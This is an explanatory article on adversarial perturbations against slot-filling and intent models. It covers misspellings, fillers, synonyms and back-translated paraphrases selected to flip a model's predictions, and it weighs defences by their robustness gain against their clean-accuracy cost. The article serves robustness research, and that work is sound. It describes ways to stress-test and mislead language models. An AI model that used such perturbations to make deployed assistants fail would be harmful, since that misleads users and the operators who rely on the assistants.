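# Defending slot-filling models against adversarial text perturbations, and measuring the cost to clean accuracy

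## The task, the perturbations and the basic scores

In slot filling, a model labels each word of a user's request to show which parameter, if any, the word belongs to. In "book a flight from San Jose to NYC", "San Jose" fills the origin slot and "NYC" fills the destination slot. Voice assistants and customer-service bots combine slot filling with intent classification, which assigns the whole request to one of a fixed set of types, in this case booking a flight. The intent determines which function the software runs, and the slots supply its arguments.

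By 2019 the best models scored above 95% on the standard test sets for both tasks. Researchers then found that small changes in wording or spelling, which would hardly trouble a human listener, could greatly reduce those scores. Some of the defences they built made the models slightly worse on unaltered requests. Whether such a defence seems worth having depends on what counts as an error, where the altered text came from and whether its labels are still correct.

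### Tags and the joint model

Slot-filling models usually mark slots with begin/inside/outside tags. "B" goes on the first word of a slot, "I" on each further word of the same slot, and "O" on every word outside the slots. Here are the correct tags for the flight request, above the output of a model that makes one mistake:

| | book | a | flight | from | San | Jose | to | NYC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
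| Correct | O | O | O | O | B-origin | I-origin | O | B-destination |
| Model | O | O | O | O | B-origin | O | O | B-destination |

The words with a correct tag of O form the carrier phrase, the part of the utterance that lies outside its slot values.

A joint model produces the intent and the tags together. Chen, Zhuo and Wang (2019), in *BERT for Joint Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, built the version that many later robustness studies took as their starting point. It uses BERT, a neural network pre-trained on books and Wikipedia, as a shared encoder. BERT splits the utterance into words or pieces of words, puts a special marker in front, and computes one vector for each item, with every vector depending on the whole utterance. A classifier on the marker's vector gives a probability for each intent. Another classifier, applied to the vector of each word (or of its first piece),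 gives a probability for each tag. Training maximises the product

p(intent, tags | utterance) = p(intent | utterance) × p(tag 1 | utterance) × … × p(tag n | utterance).

The model therefore picks each tag separately once the encoder has run. Chen and colleagues also tried a final layer that scores whole sequences of tags, but it made almost no difference. Because each vector from the shared encoder depends on every word, changing the carrier phrase can alter the tag of a city name even when the name itself is unchanged.

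Large language models can write out pairs of slots and values as text instead of producing tags. *Multi-Intent Spoken Language Understanding* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) surveys both approaches. Tagging is still used, partly because it is good at finding exact boundaries. In *SCOPE* (2026), a study of air traffic control messages, a tagging model had the best slot scores, while a system built on a language model did best on intents and on whole utterances.

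### ATIS, SNIPS and three scores

Most of the experiments use two English datasets, ATIS and SNIPS. ATIS (Airline Travel Information System) comes from recordings of people making flight reservations. It is usually split into 4,478 utterances for training, 500 for development and 893 for testing, and the training set has 21 intents and 120 slot labels. SNIPS comes from a personal voice assistant and covers requests such as playing music or booking a restaurant. It has 13,084 utterances for training and 700 each for development and testing, with 7 intents and 72 slot labels.

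Intent classification is easy on both datasets. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) reports that a single intent, asking about flights, accounts for 70.8% of the ATIS test set, so a program that always gave that answer would score 70.8% on intents. On SNIPS, 32 of the 41 open-weight language models tested in the paper got more than 80% of intents right without any training on the dataset. Intent scores on these two datasets therefore leave little room to tell good models apart, but slot filling is harder.

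Researchers report three scores:

- Intent accuracy is the share of utterances with the right intent.
- Slot F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted slots that are correct) and recall (the share of true slots that the model found). A slot counts as correct only if both its span and its type are right.
- Exact match accuracy is the share of utterances whose intent and slots are all correct. Other papers call it overall accuracy, end-to-end accuracy or semantic frame accuracy.

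In the flight example, the model gets the intent right and tags seven of the eight words correctly, for a token accuracy of 7/8. But it predicts "San" as the origin instead of "San Jose", so that slot counts as wrong. One of its two predicted slots is correct, and it finds one of the two true slots, so precision and recall are both 1/2. Slot F1 is 0.5, and exact match is 0.

Slot F1 penalizes a partly correct boundary more than an omission, because the wrong span counts as both a false positive and a false negative. If the model had missed "San Jose" altogether, token accuracy would have dropped to 6/8, but precision would have risen to 1 and slot F1 to 0.67.

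Exact match is the strictest of the scores, and Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, treat it as the one that matters most for a working assistant. It is also the score in which small weaknesses add up. If an utterance has three slots and the model gets each right 96% of the time, independently, all three are right only 88% of the time. The joint BERT model's results on unaltered text show the same gap:

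| Dataset | Intent accuracy | Slot F1 | Exact match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 97.5 | 96.1 | 88.2 |
| SNIPS | 98.6 | 97.0 | 92.8 |

*A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models* (2021) reports that the best published exact match accuracy on SNIPS rose from 73.2% in 2016 to 93.6% in 2020.

### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a change to the input that should not change its meaning. Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, picked seven kinds that are common in traffic to deployed assistants and illustrated them on the flight request. They fall roughly into three levels.

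| Level | Kind of change | Altered utterance |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Misspelling | book a flite from San Jose to NYC |
| Character | Casing | BOOK A FLIGHT FROM SAN JOSE TO NYC |
| Character | Punctuation | book a flight from San Jose to NYC. |
| Character | Abbreviation | book a flight from San Jose 2 NYC |
| Word | Synonym | reserve a flight from San Jose to NYC |
| Word | Morphological variant | start booking a flight from San Jose to NYC |
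| Phrase | Paraphrase | can you book me a flight from San Jose to NYC |

Word-level perturbations replace, insert or delete single words. Phrase-level perturbations rewrite several words together, up to a paraphrase of the whole utterance. The distinction is not sharp, since some authors count a single synonym as a paraphrase. *Know Thy Strengths* (2021), which tests models that track a user's wishes across a conversation, restricts the term to rewordings that share few words with the original, because these lower accuracy markedly. The change in the last row is mild, which matters when a paper claims robustness to paraphrase.

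Where the altered text comes from matters as much as the level at which it is altered. Natural noise consists of the slips and variations that people actually produce, and it is expensive to collect and label. A fixed test set of altered text approximates this noise. Annotators or programs alter the utterances once, and every model is tested on the same inputs. An attack tries one alteration after another on a given model until the output is wrong, so each model is tested on inputs chosen to make it fail.

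Some test sets fall between these. Einolghozati and colleagues generated paraphrases automatically and kept only those on which their undefended model changed its predicted intent. The resulting set is fixed, but the undefended model's score on it is low partly because of this selection. Another model may score higher merely because nobody selected the sentences against it.

### Keeping the labels right

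For a classification test to be fair, an altered sentence must keep its single label. Even that can fail, as Einolghozati and colleagues point out, because "cancel the alarm" and "pause the alarm" might pass for paraphrases but have different intents in their dataset.

Slot filling labels every word, so there are more ways for a perturbation to make the labels wrong. Changing "NYC" to "Boston" keeps the tag but changes the slot's value, while replacing "San Jose" with "tomorrow" requires a different tag. Swapping "from" with "to" reverses the roles of the two cities, although their names stay the same. A paraphrase such as "I need to be in NYC, find me something out of San Jose" reverses the order of the slots, and the original eight tags no longer match the words. A perturbation can also remove a slot, as when machine translation into Czech and back turned "is the snow gone in seattle" into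 "the snows gone", which has no location to tag. In these cases, scoring a model against the old labels would count correct predictions as errors.

So whoever alters the text must also realign the labels. The safest method is to leave slot values unchanged. Sengupta and colleagues told their annotators to change only the carrier phrase. Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, protected slot words when their toolkit, LAUG, swapped, inserted or deleted words at random. This leaves errors inside slot values untested, although real users make them too. LAUG has a separate operation that replaces slot values in both the text and the labels, such as changing "Cambridge" to "Liverpool".

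Paraphrases need more work. LAUG uses a language model to rewrite the utterance, then looks for the slot values by approximate string matching. It restores the original value where the rewriting has damaged it, and discards paraphrases that have lost or gained information. For simulated speech recognition, which turns text into audio and back, LAUG deliberately keeps the errors. "Leicester" may come back as "lester", and "lester" becomes the new correct value. If a value is too garbled to find, its slot is removed from the labels and isn't scored. This is practical, but it makes the test easier than real use, where a user whose destination was lost in transcription still wants to go there. Human checkers accepted between 96.7% and 99.2% of the labels across LAUG's four methods.

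The remaining option is to relabel the altered text. Einolghozati and colleagues relabelled their test set by hand, with two annotators for each sentence and a third to settle disagreements. For the much larger training set, they used self-training, in which an existing model tags the new sentences. This saves manual work, but the model's mistakes become training labels.

### How far scores fall: the NATURE benchmark

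Alfonso-Hermelo, Rashid and colleagues (2021), in *NATURE*, set out to measure the damage from changes typical of speech. Their benchmark has ten operators, each making one small change to an utterance and keeping the original tags for the unchanged words. Four insert a filler such as "like" or "if you can" at different positions. Five replace a word with a synonym. To find one, the program hides a word of a chosen type, has BERT propose substitutes and keeps those of the same part of speech. The last replaces a word with one that sounds similar, found by comparing phonetic spellings.

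They applied the operators to the test sets of ATIS, SNIPS and NLU-ED, a crowdsourced dataset of about 25,000 utterances. The table gives exact match accuracy for the stronger of their two models, Stack-Prop+BERT, a joint model with a BERT encoder trained only on unaltered text.

| Operator | Example | ATIS | SNIPS | NLU-ED | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | add tune to sxsw fresh playlist | 86.2 | 87.9 | 67.8 | 80.6 |
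| Filler before verb | like add tune to sxsw fresh playlist | 85.6 | 79.3 | 65.7 | 76.9 |
| Synonym, stop word | add tune the sxsw fresh playlist | 76.5 | 74.3 | 60.2 | 70.3 |
| Filler at start | okay so add tune to sxsw fresh playlist | 85.8 | 54.9 | 63.9 | 68.2 |
| Filler after verb | add tune actually to sxsw fresh playlist | 80.3 | 57.1 | 63.6 | 67.0 |
| Synonym, verb | play tune to sxsw fresh playlist | 63.6 | 66.7 | 56.5 | 62.3 |
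| Similar sound | add tua to sxsw fresh playlist | 72.5 | 45.3 | 57.6 | 58.5 |
| Synonym, any type | mix tune to sxsw fresh playlist | 54.4 | 61.6 | 53.5 | 56.5 |
| Synonym, adjective | add tune to sxsw cool playlist | 42.4 | 44.4 | 47.2 | 44.7 |
| Synonym, adverb | add prior to sxsw fresh playlist | 43.9 | 41.9 | 45.4 | 43.7 |
| Filler at end | add tune to sxsw fresh playlist if you can | 54.1 | 13.1 | 53.6 | 40.3 |

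The paper's headline claim that accuracy can drop by up to 40% refers to the last row, where average accuracy over three datasets falls by 40 percentage points, from 80.6 to 40.3, so the model gets wrong half of the utterances it used to get right. On SNIPS alone, accuracy falls by 75 points.

How harmful a perturbation appears depends a lot on the choice of score. With a filler at the end of each ATIS utterance, intent accuracy falls by 0.2 points and slot F1 by 6.8, but exact match falls by 32.1. For example, if every utterance has three slots and a filler causes the model to add one spurious slot in half of them, slot F1 is still 0.92, while exact match drops to 0.5.

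Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues asked 14 researchers to judge 120 of the altered utterances. The researchers found about 94% of the slot labels reasonable, close to the figure for unaltered controls, but only 86% to 89% of the intent labels, against about 97.5% for the controls. The examples suggest that some alterations change the intent, since someone who says "play tune" instead of "add tune" has arguably asked for something else. The adverb operator is severe partly because it replaces a noun when an utterance has no adverb, as when it changed "tune" to "prior", and nouns are often slot values. Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues take the large drops for adjectives and adverbs as a sign that models rely on those words as clues, but some of the drop probably comes from damaged slot values.

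The filler results are harder to dismiss because fillers leave every original word in place, although one closing filler, "right now", could pass for a genuine time expression in a weather request. A further test supports the same conclusion. Adding or removing a final punctuation mark with CheckList, a general tool for testing language models, lowered mean exact match accuracy from 80.6 to 26.6. The models had evidently learned a good deal about how utterances in the training data end.

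NATURE also comes in two mixed versions. The Random version applies one randomly chosen operator to each utterance and lowers the mean to 59.0. The Hard version applies whichever operator leaves a separate BERT model least confident in the correct answer, and lowers the mean to 28.9. Random is the better guide to casual variation, though neither version reflects how often real users speak in these ways. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) later reported a similar effect in large language models, where rewording benchmark questions as casual speech reliably lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 model-benchmark pairs.

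### Clean cost and robustness gain

Defences act either during training or at inference. Training-time defences change how the model learns, for instance through data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training utterances to the training set. Inference-time defences leave the trained model unchanged and act on each request, for instance by correcting its spelling first or by taking a vote over the model's predictions for several altered copies. Inference-time defences usually add some delay to every request, whereas augmentation requires extra computation during training.

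Two differences describe what any such defence does. Call a model's score on the original test set its clean score, and the same metric on the altered version its perturbed score. Then

clean cost = clean score of the undefended model − clean score of the defended model,

robustness gain = perturbed score of the defended model − perturbed score of the undefended model.

Both are measured in points. A negative clean cost means the defence also improved accuracy on ordinary text. Whether a defence raises overall accuracy also depends on how much of the traffic is perturbed. Its break-even share is the fraction of perturbed traffic above which overall accuracy rises.

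Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues supply a first case. They doubled the training data with one altered copy of each utterance, using six standard methods such as keyboard errors and synonyms, and retrained Stack-Prop+BERT. In exact match accuracy the result was:

| Dataset | Clean score | Clean cost | Gain on Random | Gain on Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 86.2 → 83.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 19.1 |
| SNIPS | 87.9 → 85.3 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 14.2 |
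| NLU-ED | 67.8 → 66.2 | 1.6 | −0.1 | 1.8 |

(The SNIPS gain on Random comes from the paper's full results, because its summary table lists the weaker model's scores there.) On ATIS, the same defence seems to gain much more on the Hard set than it loses on clean text, while its gain on the Random set roughly equals that loss. The size of the loss also depends on the metric, since clean ATIS scores fall by 2.9 points in exact match but only 1.0 in slot F1.

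Defending a model does not always lower its score on clean text. Liu and colleagues trained five models on two dialogue datasets with LAUG's altered utterances added, and measured F1 over intents and slots together. The change in clean F1 ranged from a gain of 1.6 points to a loss of 0.6, and average robustness gains ranged from 2.2 to 8.2 points. Their test sets used the same four kinds of alteration as the training data, which inflates the robustness gains, and F1 is more lenient than exact match. The quality of the labels may also matter. One of the six methods in the NATURE experiment replaced words with their antonyms, so that "find a tv series" became "lose a tv series" but kept its old label.

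## Back-translation and logit pairing in a weather and alarm assistant

In 2019, Einolghozati and colleagues tested two defences against paraphrases on a model that handles requests about weather and alarms. One defence adds machine-made paraphrases to the training data. The other, logit pairing, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between the model's raw outputs for a sentence and its paraphrase. Both raised accuracy on a hard set of paraphrases by similar amounts, but logit pairing reduced accuracy on ordinary requests far more.

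### The model and the adversarial test set

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2018) collected the requests for *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Multilingual Task Oriented Dialog* by asking native English speakers how they would phrase each kind of request. Einolghozati and colleagues used the weather and alarm queries, which have 11 intents and 7 slot types. They had about 25,000 queries for training, 3,000 for development and 7,000 for testing. For example, "What's the weather in Sydney today" has the intent weather/find, a location slot and a datetime slot.

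The model has two bidirectional LSTM layers, which read the sentence word by word in both directions and keep a running memory, followed by one output layer for the intent and another for the slot tags. Unlike the joint BERT model, it has no large pre-trained encoder, so its training probably covered fewer ways of saying the same thing. It scored 87.1% in exact match on the original test set, but it could get "When is dusk" right and "When is the sunset" wrong.

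To build a test set of such failures, Einolghozati and colleagues went through three steps:

1. They generated variants of every test query, mostly by back-translation, which means translating a sentence into another language and then back again. They went through Spanish and Czech with Facebook's internal translator, and through Czech again with a public one, Nematus. They also trained an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input sentence, and added random noise to its internal summary of the sentence so that it produced something slightly different. From each source they kept the five best candidates.
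2. They kept only those variants for which the undefended model predicted a different intent than it had for the original query.
3. Annotators relabelled a sample of these by hand and threw out sentences that were meaningless or ambiguous.

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018) had already used machine-generated paraphrases to mislead models for sentiment analysis and textual entailment, where each input needs only one label. In the assistant data, back-translation through Spanish tended to add articles and "-ing" forms ("pausing my current alarm"), while back-translation through Czech changed the verbs more ("suspend my current alarm"). The autoencoder changed the meaning most, turning "are the roads icy" into "are the roads snowy".

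The undefended model's exact match accuracy on the four resulting test sets ranged from 21.4% to 34.2%, with an average of 29.2%. Every sentence in these sets had changed the model's prediction, and an exact match requires the new intent to be correct. So in at least about 29% of cases, either the paraphrase had changed the intent or the model had been wrong about the original query. Einolghozati and colleagues rarely saw the model correct an earlier mistake in this way, so a good part of the test set consists of sentences that are not paraphrases by the dataset's own definitions of the intents.

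### Training on back-translated queries

Einolghozati and colleagues augmented the training data by putting its queries through Facebook's translator in the same way, again keeping up to five variants of each. Every variant then needed an intent and a full set of slot tags.

They copied the intent from the original query, since it usually survives translation, and used self-training for the tags, with the undefended model labelling the new sentences. They then trained a model on both sets of queries, with

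loss = loss on original queries + 0.1 × loss on back-translated queries.

The weight of 0.1 made little difference. Even with equal weights, accuracy on the clean development set fell by less than a point.

Both the intent labels and the slot labels can be wrong. A copied intent is wrong whenever the translation has changed what the user is asking for, and the test set suggests that this happens. If the undefended model fails to recognise an unusual way of giving a time, the new model learns that those words belong to no slot.

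Later projects transferred labels in other ways. *Comparing Data Augmentation Methods for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2024) replaces slot values with numbered placeholders, translates the sentence into French and back, and then restores the values. This preserves the labels but adds no new ways of expressing a value. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026), a study of Hausa and Fongbe, aligns labels by word position and accepts some errors. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses a similar method in Bengali and notes that a label can land on an unrelated word when translation changes the order or length of the sentence. Self-training instead bases the labels on the new sentence itself.

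### Logit pairing

Logits are the raw scores a classifier computes for each possible label before converting them into probabilities. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced pairing for image recognition. In ordinary adversarial training, a model learns to give an image and its altered copy the same label, but it gets no information that the two are closer to each other than to other images with that label. The pairing term supplies this information.

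Einolghozati and colleagues paired each training query with its back-translated paraphrases. In adversarial logit pairing, as they call it, the loss becomes

loss = loss on original queries + (λ / P) × Σ over pairs [ d(I, I′) + Σ over shared slots d(S, S′) ].

Here I and I′ are the intent logits for the query and its paraphrase, S and S′ are the logits for a slot that both contain, d is the mean squared difference, P is the number of pairs, and λ is a weight, set to 0.01. Suppose the logits for three intents are (4, 1, 0) for a query and (1, 3, 0) for its paraphrase. Then d = (9 + 4 + 0)/3 = 4.33, and training reduces d by moving either set of logits towards the other. The intent part needs no labels, but the slot part needs the positions of the slots in the paraphrase. Self-training supplies these positions, and the method matches slots with the same label from left to right. Pairing the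 paraphrases of a query with one another also helped.

The word "adversarial" is slightly misleading here because the translator produced these paraphrases without regard to the model's errors. Kannan and colleagues, by contrast, used altered images that an attack had optimised to cause errors.

Clean logit pairing uses only unaltered data. Kannan and colleagues paired images at random, usually from different classes, and were surprised that this seemed to make models of handwritten digits and house numbers more robust. Random pairing worked very badly on the assistant, so Einolghozati and colleagues paired queries that had the same intent and slot labels.

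By then the image results already looked doubtful. Kannan and colleagues had reported 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reduced the accuracy of a network trained with the method to 0.6%. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found that a digit classifier with clean pairing scored 62.4% under an attack with default settings but 4.1% once they let the attack take larger steps and restart many times. Pairing had mostly made the errors harder for the attack to find. A fixed set of paraphrases avoids this problem because it involves no search that could get stuck. But using a fixed set also meant that nobody attacked the defended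 assistant, so its scores don't measure accuracy under attack.

### What the defences gained and cost

The table gives exact match accuracy, with the adversarial score averaged over the four test sets. The ensemble combines the predictions of five undefended models trained from different random starting points.

| Model | Clean score | Clean cost | Adversarial score | Robustness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
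| Undefended | 87.1 | – | 29.2 | – |
| Ensemble of five | 88.2 | −1.1 | 31.2 | 2.0 |
| Augmentation (Spanish) | 86.8 | 0.3 | 39.1 | 9.9 |
| Augmentation (Czech) | 86.8 | 0.3 | 39.0 | 9.8 |
| Augmentation (both) | 86.4 | 0.7 | 40.3 | 11.1 |
| Clean pairing | 84.9 | 2.2 | 25.3 | −3.9 |
| Adversarial pairing (Spanish) | 84.7 | 2.4 | 37.2 | 8.0 |
| Adversarial pairing + augmentation (Spanish) | 83.8 | 3.3 | 38.3 | 9.1 |
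| Adversarial pairing + augmentation (both) | 83.6 | 3.5 | 41.3 | 12.1 |
| All three methods (both) | 82.9 | 4.2 | 40.7 | 11.5 |

Augmentation with both languages raises accuracy on perturbed queries by 11.1 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points, or about 50 of the 7,000 clean test queries. Adding adversarial logit pairing raises accuracy on perturbed queries by one more point, but the model gets nearly 200 more clean queries wrong. With Spanish alone, adding pairing to augmentation lowers both accuracies.

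Einolghozati and colleagues conclude that the combination works best on the adversarial sets, but their conclusion rests on that one-point difference. They report neither the sizes of the sets nor how much scores vary between training runs. If each set had 500 sentences, the average would have a standard error of about 1.1 points from sampling alone, so the difference could easily be chance. Sengupta and colleagues later retested pairing on BERT and found no overall benefit from adding it to augmentation.

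### How far the gains carry over

Facebook's translator produced both the training paraphrases and two of the four test sets. Splitting up the robustness gain shows how much this matters:

| Model | Facebook, Spanish | Facebook, Czech | Nematus, Czech | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 2.3 | −0.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Augmentation (Spanish) | 20.1 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| Augmentation (Czech) | 10.6 | 16.5 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
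| Augmentation (both) | 19.4 | 13.2 | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| Clean pairing | −0.3 | −12.9 | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| Adversarial pairing (Spanish) | 23.9 | 1.3 | 8.0 | −1.1 |
| Adversarial pairing + augmentation (both) | 21.1 | 14.3 | 13.0 | −0.2 |

Training on Czech paraphrases gains 16.5 points on Czech paraphrases from the same translator, but only 8.6 on those from Nematus. The gain also shrinks when the language changes. Training on Spanish paraphrases gains 20.1 points on Spanish and 7.2 on Czech. A fair amount of the improvement therefore carries over to a different translator or language.

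Much less of the gain carries over to the autoencoder's sentences. Augmentation with both languages gains only 3.2 points on them. Einolghozati and colleagues count the gains there as evidence that the defence transfers to unfamiliar paraphrases, but the ensemble gains 2.6 points without training on any paraphrases. Adversarial pairing alone gains nothing. Adding clean pairing gives the best score on these sentences, 5.9 points above the undefended model, but also the largest drop in clean accuracy.

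The overall average therefore overstates the benefit of augmentation. Augmentation with both languages yields an average gain of 16.3 points on the two test sets from Facebook's translator and about 6 on the other two. The lower figure is probably a better guide to the gain with real users, since they do not use machine translation to phrase their requests.

### Does pairing remove weakly correlated features?

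Einolghozati and colleagues suggest that logit pairing lowers clean accuracy because it stops the model from using weakly correlated features, cues that are each only slightly informative about the right answer. They take the idea from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018). *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* uses a simple mathematical model to show how this could produce a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

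In that model, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature matches it with probability p, say 95%. Many weak features each lean only slightly towards the right label, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on them. An attacker who can shift every feature by a small amount can make all the weak ones lean the wrong way. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has accuracy under attack of at most

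δ × p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, this is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most 19% under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. Dropping the weak features therefore lowers clean accuracy and raises robustness.

Adversarial pairing fits this pattern, since it lost 2.4 points on clean queries and gained 8.0 on adversarial ones. Clean pairing doesn't, because both scores fell. Einolghozati and colleagues say that weak features might have helped on both test sets. That is possible, since a paraphrase leaves many incidental cues in place, whereas the attacker in the theorem reverses them all. But if losing weak features can either raise or lower the adversarial score, the explanation fits any result. It also doesn't explain why nearly all of clean pairing's drop in adversarial score occurs on one of the two Czech sets.

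Simpler explanations are possible. Einolghozati and colleagues trained the clean-pairing model for 25 epochs instead of 20, at one-tenth of the undefended model's learning rate, and they report no undefended model with those settings. In adversarial pairing, the loss term changes the logits of both the original query and its paraphrase. A bad paraphrase can therefore move the original query's logits away from the right answer, while in augmentation it only adds one poor example with a low weight.

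Tsipras and colleagues tested their account on handwritten digits. They found that a robust linear classifier gave no weight to features below a certain level of correlation, and that ordinary training on only the well-correlated features also produced a robust model. One could run a similar test here by removing words only loosely associated with an intent and checking whether the scores change as they do under logit pairing. Einolghozati and colleagues report no such test, so their explanation remains a guess.

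### A test set made of the undefended model's failures

Choosing test sentences that the undefended model got wrong could by itself have produced a large gain. Two equally robust models might each fail on 10% of paraphrases and have half of those failures in common. On a test set made up of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second 50%.

*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) measured the reverse of this effect in a benchmark that compares success rates with and without added "skills". In cases selected because the baseline had succeeded at least 80% of the time, adding a skill seemed to lower success by 16.1 percentage points, but the loss was 0.5 points on held-out trials of the same cases. Selecting cases where the baseline had failed would exaggerate gains in the same way.

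For the assistant, a second undefended model trained from a different random start would be the equivalent of a held-out trial. The ensemble comes close to this, and it gained only 2.0 points. Retrained models evidently fail on most of the same sentences, so most of augmentation's 11.1-point gain on them is probably real. Clean pairing's result also shows that a model does not score higher here merely by being different.

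Using the ensemble does not rule out a bias against this type of model in general. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 pre-trained models in turn to filter the easy examples out of four test sets. Almost every model ranked several places lower on the examples it had been used to select, and none ranked higher. Stronger filtering models also left more examples on which human annotators had disagreed. Phang and colleagues advise against using the selecting model to measure how difficult such a set is. By that standard, the undefended assistant's 29.2% does not measure how well it handles paraphrases, because the score omits every paraphrase on which its predicted intent stayed the same.

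The same omission favors the defended models. If augmentation causes new errors on paraphrases that the undefended model handled correctly, the test leaves out most of them. Running both models on a random sample of all the paraphrases would have counted both the errors that augmentation fixes and those it introduces.

### Intents or slots

Because the test set included a paraphrase only if it changed the predicted intent, it excluded paraphrases that made the model miss a city or a time but left the intent unchanged. Although exact match also counts slots, the adversarial scores therefore provide a good deal of evidence about intents but little about the robustness of slot filling.

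On clean text, the balance is probably reversed, with slots accounting for more of the loss than intents. Schuster and colleagues' English model, trained on weather, alarm and reminder queries, got 99.1% intent accuracy and 90.9% exact match accuracy. Wrong intents can account for at most 0.9 of the 9.1 points lost, so about nine in ten of the failed utterances had only slot errors. If the assistant started from similar accuracy, intent errors would have to rise roughly fivefold to explain the whole 3.5-point loss on clean text. Exact match can't confirm that the loss came from slots, because it doesn't separate slot errors from intent errors.

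Two experiments that scored the tasks separately support the same conclusion. Schuster and colleagues machine-translated English queries into Spanish and Thai, added them to the training data for models in those languages, and transferred the slot labels automatically. Sengupta and colleagues added English queries back-translated through Chinese to a BERT model's training data, and labelled a slot value only if back-translation left it unchanged.

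| Test set | Intent accuracy | Slot F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 97.3 → 98.5 | 81.0 → 80.6 |
| Thai | 95.1 → 97.4 | 87.3 → 80.4 |
| ATIS, original | 97.9 → 97.3 | 94.5 → 93.2 |
| ATIS, paraphrased | 77.8 → 91.4 | 89.8 → 88.8 |
| SNIPS, original | 98.3 → 98.6 | 97.0 → 94.3 |
| SNIPS, paraphrased | 98.5 → 98.5 | 94.9 → 92.5 |

Slot F1 fell in every row, even on the paraphrases that the augmentation was meant to help with, while intent accuracy fell in only one row. Schuster and colleagues attribute the drop in slot F1 to noisy slot labels. The labelling in the BERT experiment is also clearly flawed, because when translation rewords a slot value, the training data labels the new words as filling no slot. Self-training may avoid some of these errors, but Einolghozati and colleagues did not report slot F1, so their results don't show whether it did.

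## Adversarial training on word embeddings

Both paraphrase defences needed slot labels for new sentences, and errors in those labels probably reduced the models' slot accuracy to some extent. Adversarial training on word embeddings avoids this problem because it leaves the text unchanged and alters only the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. "San Jose" keeps its position and slot labels, while the vectors for "San" and "Jose" shift slightly in whatever direction most increases the model's error.

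*Balanced Joint Adversarial Training for Robust Intent Detection and Slot Filling* (Cao, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to intents and slots together. The method improved small models on both clean and misspelled text, but it barely improved BERT on clean text.

### The perturbation and the loss

The small models use LSTM layers to process combined word and character embeddings, and a final layer to score whole sequences of slot tags. Cao and colleagues built two versions, one that summarises the utterance for the intent classifier by attention and another that uses max-pooling. The joint loss is the sum of an intent loss and a slot loss, each the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer.

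Each training step then has three parts:

1. Compute the joint loss on the clean utterance, and its gradient g with respect to the embeddings. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
2. Add to the embeddings the perturbation η = ε × g / ‖g‖, which has the direction of g and the length ε.
3. Compute the joint loss again on the perturbed embeddings, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the sum of the two joint losses.

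Suppose an utterance has one word with a two-number embedding, (0.5, −1.0), and the loss gradient g there is (3, 4), with length 5. With ε = 0.08, the value Cao and colleagues used for the small models, the perturbation η is 0.08 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.048, 0.064), and the perturbed embedding is (0.548, −0.936). The loss should rise by about ε × ‖g‖ = 0.4. If the clean losses were 0.10 for the intent and 0.50 for the slots, the perturbed losses might be 0.15 and 0.85.

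A model could make such small perturbations harmless just by learning very large embeddings. To prevent this, Cao and colleagues rescale the embeddings to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and do the same for the undefended models to keep the comparison fair.

The intent loss and the slot loss can differ by a factor of ten, so a perturbation may raise one a lot and hardly affect the other. The balanced version of the method therefore adds a third term to the loss, the balance factor:

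α = | (perturbed intent loss − clean intent loss) / clean intent loss − (perturbed slot loss − clean slot loss) / clean slot loss |

A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. In the example, the intent loss rises by 50% and the slot loss by 70%, so α = 0.2 and the full loss is 0.60 + 1.00 + 0.20 = 1.80. Training was much steadier with this term than without it, when the gap between perturbed and clean loss kept fluctuating even after 40 passes through the training data.

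The balance factor is an odd thing to minimise because it is zero whenever both losses rise by the same proportion, even if both double. It can also become very large when one clean loss is close to zero. If the clean intent loss in the example were 0.01 and rose to 0.06, its relative rise would be 5 and α would be 4.3, three times the rest of the loss. Training would then mostly even out the relative rises in the two losses instead of reducing the losses themselves. Cao and colleagues do not report how large the balance factor became in practice.

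### Results on clean text

The table shows each undefended model's clean score, followed by its score with balanced adversarial training. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

| Model | ATIS slot F1 | ATIS exact match | SNIPS slot F1 | SNIPS exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, attention | 93.9 → 95.3 | 80.5 → 84.6 | 89.7 → 93.7 | 75.8 → 84.1 |
| LSTM, max-pooling | 93.4 → 95.1 | 79.6 → 84.2 | 90.2 → 93.1 | 77.7 → 83.3 |
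| DistilBERT | 95.5 → 96.1 | 87.7 → 88.4 | 96.4 → 96.2 | 91.8 → 91.7 |
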